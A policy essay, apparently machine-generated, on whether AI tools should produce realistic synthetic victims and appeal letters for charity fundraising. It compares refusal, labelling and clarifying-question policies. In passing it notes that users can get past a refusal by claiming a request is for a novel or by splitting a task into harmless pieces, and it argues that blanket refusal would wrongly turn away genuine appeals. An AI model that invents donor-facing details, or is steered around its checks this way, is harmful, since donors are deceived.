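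Realistic pictures can also be acceptable when the people shown take part. In its "Gallery of Hope", which IBT praises, Breast Cancer Now used AI to create pictures of women with incurable breast cancer in the futures they imagined for themselves. The charity said clearly that AI had made the pictures, and nobody could have photographed those futures.

In November 2026, after heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza, social media users shared a picture of a film crew around a flooded tent as proof that the media were staging children's suffering. The picture was AI-generated, according to Driver's *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*. A charity that passes off a synthetic flood victim as real gives people who deny real floods a real example of fakery to cite.

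The model should not supply a realistic image of a victim of a particular flood for a donation page without a visible label. It can offer a drawing instead, or help the charity ask people at the scene for photographs. If the charity still wants a realistic face, the label should be inside the picture, so that it survives reposting unless someone crops it out. Arango and colleagues' results suggest that labels deter donors least in disaster relief appeals.

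A request for a plea is easiest to judge when the user reveals that the speaker is invented, the recipient is real and the recipient will be asked for money. The model should refuse it. Without those facts, the model may not be able to tell a scammer from a real engineer on an oil rig whose bank has frozen his account, because both might ask for help with the same message. A single conversation may not be enough to distinguish them, but the provider can recognise a scammer who has used one account to pose as a rig engineer, a surgeon and a widowed colonel in one week. The target may have told nobody about the relationship, so the provider can't count on a friend or relative to step in.

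A user may ask for a sample scam message to teach people how to recognise fraud, and the wording may be identical to a message the model has just refused to write. A teacher needs an example rather than a working message, so the model can mark the warning signs within the text, use an imaginary bank and leave out payment details. INTERPOL (2026) runs a public campaign about scammers who use AI to mimic friends, colleagues and loved ones, and people who teach the same lesson locally need examples. A thief can remove the notes, but he gains little from one generic message. If the user asks for fifty versions aimed at recently widowed men in Ohio, the teaching purpose is no longer believable.

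### Responsibility lies with users and buyers

Joaquín Abela, Freepik's chief executive, defended the AI pictures of poverty on his site in an interview with Down. He said that the site's users make the pictures and customers choose to buy them, and that if customers around the world want images of a certain kind, "there is absolutely nothing that anyone can do." He can conclude from this that the platform isn't responsible only if he also assumes that nobody is responsible for what they can't prevent.

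The weak premise is the one about what the site can prevent. Abela told the same interviewer that Freepik had been "injecting diversity" into its pictures of lawyers and chief executives, so it could change what buyers saw. Freepik has since renamed itself Magnific, and its *AI generation guidelines* describe how it flags violent images and prompts. According to Somantix Ledger's *Freepik Becomes Magnific*, the company's new terms also ban deceptive techniques, such as deepfakes, that distort people's behaviour and may cause harm. When PetaPixel searched Freepik for "poverty" in 2025, the results it published were all AI-made, so a buyer who wanted a photograph had to look harder for one.

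Adobe, which runs a competing stock library, takes on more responsibility. Adobe (2024) said that it had tripled its moderation team and that audits had led it to reclassify or remove more than 100,000 items. Contributors may not give AI pictures titles that imply a newsworthy event, and customers who use stock content to deceive people can lose their rights to it. A year later, Down found Adobe selling licences, at about £60, for pictures with captions such as "Asian children swim in a river full of waste". Adobe declined to comment. Its rules on invented events did not cover stereotyped scenes with no date or place.

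Alenichev responds that neither company should ever have let such pictures be published. Abela could reply that removing them would only send buyers to another site. Light Stalking, a photography site, reports that Adobe admits it can't ultimately control how people use its stock. A platform therefore can't guarantee a good outcome, but it should still try to prevent misuse.

Reda Sadki makes a better version of the argument. He wants organisations such as the WHO and Plan International to answer for the campaigns they approve instead of blaming software. He is right about the organisations, but the provider can share responsibility for the same appeal. When its model writes the appeal, the provider also contributes more than a stock library does. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues surveyed experiments in fields including charitable giving and found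 that these models had often been as persuasive as people, or more so.

### Refuse realistic victims in any request for money

Under this rule, a model would never produce a realistic person in need for an appeal. The case for it is that people take a realistic face or life story as a sign that the person exists and give partly for this reason, but the model can't check whether the person exists. A mistaken belief can cost people money, so the model should refuse whenever it can't rule one out.

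None of the critics has proposed exactly this for all models, but some come close. IBT wants charities to stop buying AI stock images so that the market for them will "wither and die". Barollier has ruled out synthetic people in Gavi's own communications. Both positions leave the decision to charities, which is easier to defend than a company deciding for all of them. After the Lily Jay case, Caritas Australia (2026) wrote that it was still "constantly grappling" with the balance between efficiency and authenticity.

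A rule against generating realistic victims for requests for money fails worst on text. If a mother asks a chatbot to help her write an appeal for her daughter's operation, the model can't rule out that she made the girl up. A model that applied the rule strictly would refuse her, but a thief would still get his story by saying it was for a novel.

A defender could limit the rule to pictures, since the mother has photographs of her daughter, and accept that it won't stop thieves. The rule would then serve to interrupt honest staff in a hurry, who might not have thought about what donors would assume. This is a reasonable aim, but a question or a visible label would achieve it just as well, without blocking the charity that intends to label its picture or the survivor who wants a different face on screen.

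### Permit the person, refuse the pretence

The third position holds that inventing a suffering person, as novelists do, harms nobody, and that deception begins only when someone being asked for money, a signature or a vote believes the person exists. A provider that knowingly writes the words that cause this belief is helping to deceive. It should therefore create the character but decline to help present her as real.

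Adobe holds something close to this view about pictures. It sells synthetic images of people but forbids customers to mislead the public with them. Its explicit labeling rule covers editorial use, which might not include a fundraising letter. Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, so Claude isn't lying when it writes fiction or a one-sided essay on request. Whether Claude should help someone else deceive depends on the harm it would do. Neither company mentions charity appeals in these passages, so applying them to Amara goes beyond what they state.

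One objection is that users don't need a model's help to present an invented person as real. They can generate the portrait and type "Meet Amara" themselves. If they also want help with the letter, they can ask for it in harmless pieces. Anthropic expects people to split up harmful tasks and recommends thinking about broad policies rather than individual responses, but a model that sees only one piece has little information to reason from.

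A rule can be worth having even if people can evade it. It covers cases where the user has said that the person is invented, and cases where the model itself poses as the person, as when a chatbot answers donors as Amara. Anthropic lets operators give Claude a persona with another name, but they may not make it claim to be human when somebody sincerely asks, or make it use deceptive tactics that could harm users. A chatbot that plays a hungry child for donors who think she is real clearly breaks the rule against harmful deception, even if no donor ever asks whether she is human.

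Anthropic says that when a user lies to the model, at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm shifts to that user. This seems fair, provided that the model did not ignore an obvious sign of the lie.

### Mark everything and let others judge

Providers know how a picture was made but little about how it is used. Platforms and regulators can see the appeal, the payments and the complaints, but not always how the picture was made. If every provider marked its output, platforms and regulators would have both kinds of information, and providers would not have to guess users' motives. The European and Californian laws on AI content come closest to this approach, although the European rules also ban some uses outright.

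The position depends on platforms and regulators acting too. After a building collapsed in Brooklyn in November 2026, New York's attorney general told donors how to verify fundraisers and report suspected scams, according to *James warns of charity scams targeting donations for Brooklyn collapse victims* (2026). The advice was sensible, but it left donors to judge much for themselves, and they usually can't read a hidden watermark or find out whether a child in an appeal exists.

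A mark also shows only whether AI made the file, so Khalil's staged film would not have carried one. Supporters can reply that a mark is a clue for investigators, who will look at the rest of the case. That argument holds as long as platforms also treat the mark as a clue. If they restrict every marked appeal, they will penalize charities that used a compliant tool and miss people who used a downloaded model or a stolen photograph.

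| Test | Users and buyers are responsible | Refuse realistic victims | Refuse false presentation | Mark everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent | The provider doesn't judge intent | The thief says it is for a novel | He says she is real | The provider doesn't judge intent |
| Open-weight models | Buyers remain answerable | The thief uses one | The thief uses one | He can remove the marking step |
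| Small charities | No new burden | They lose cheap pictures, including honest ones | They add a sentence | No burden until a platform acts on the mark |
| Disclosure penalty | Charities can avoid it by saying nothing | Nothing to disclose | It falls on charities that tell the truth | It falls on them once viewers see the mark |
| False alarms | None from the provider | Families with true stories, if the rule covers text | Few, if the user has admitted the invention | Real photographs with small AI edits |

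None of the four positions deals with a thief who runs his own model. Sites that host appeals, payment companies and banks have to stop him, because he needs them to collect the money. A provider should therefore judge its rules mainly by their effect on people who use its service and might be persuaded to behave better. By that measure, refusing false presentation does best, and hidden marks on pictures are an easy addition. Refusing false presentation still doesn't settle the most common case, in which the user hasn't said whether Amara exists.

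### Asking first

The model could ask the user for clarification, as Anthropic already says Claude should when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require contributors to tick a box marked "People and Property are fictional" when a synthetic picture appears to show a person. Bracegirdle proposed a plain sentence for charities to print beside AI pictures, and Hann argues that charities should ask how to use AI images ethically rather than whether to use them. This section proposes combining these ideas in a writing or image tool, which none of the sources proposes in full.

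The question of whether a person is real would come up only when someone wants an appeal about a particular person in need and hasn't said. A human copywriter would ask, "Is this about one particular child, and what do you know about her?" That gets the same information and improves the letter, without insulting a mother by asking whether her daughter exists.

If the child in a charity's letter is real, the model should use only the facts it receives. A language model asked for a moving letter will readily invent details such as a leaking roof or an empty plate. The charity could then mislead its donors about the child without having made anything up itself. Where a detail is missing, the model can leave a gap for the charity to fill.

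If the child is a composite, the model can write the letter and include a line such as "Amara is not one child. Her story combines those of several girls we met this year." If the child is invented, the line would have to say that she is an example. If the story is real but the face is not, a caption can say so and explain why. If the user doesn't say whether the child is real, the model would include the line in the draft and explain how to remove it if she is.

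Organisations that write many appeals shouldn't have to confirm the source of each story. An operator that sells fundraising software could tell the model once that every story comes from a case file, and take responsibility for checking this. A two-person charity using the software could then rely on that check instead of setting up its own.

The objection that users can hide their intent applies here too, because a thief will say that Amara is real. But his answer will be a false statement in writing. American fraud law requires proof that a fundraiser knew a claim was false, and the answer might help prove this if the provider kept the conversation and a court ordered its release. An honest charity could use the record to show that it had considered whether Amara was real.

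The disclosure penalty is a more serious problem, because it gives charities a reason to delete the disclosure. A model can reduce the penalty by including a true reason for the substitution, or avoid it by suggesting that the charity feature a real child whose family agrees. It shouldn't offer a reason the charity hasn't given. In the experiments, explanations such as saving money reassured donors, but a model that added them automatically would be making excuses for charities without knowing whether they were true.

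Nobody yet knows how many users would keep the line. A provider could find out by asking a group of charities to share the letters they eventually send, half of them written with a tool that asks the question and half with one that doesn't. If most of the charities deleted the line, the question would do little to help donors, and the provider would have a better case for refusing to write the letter.
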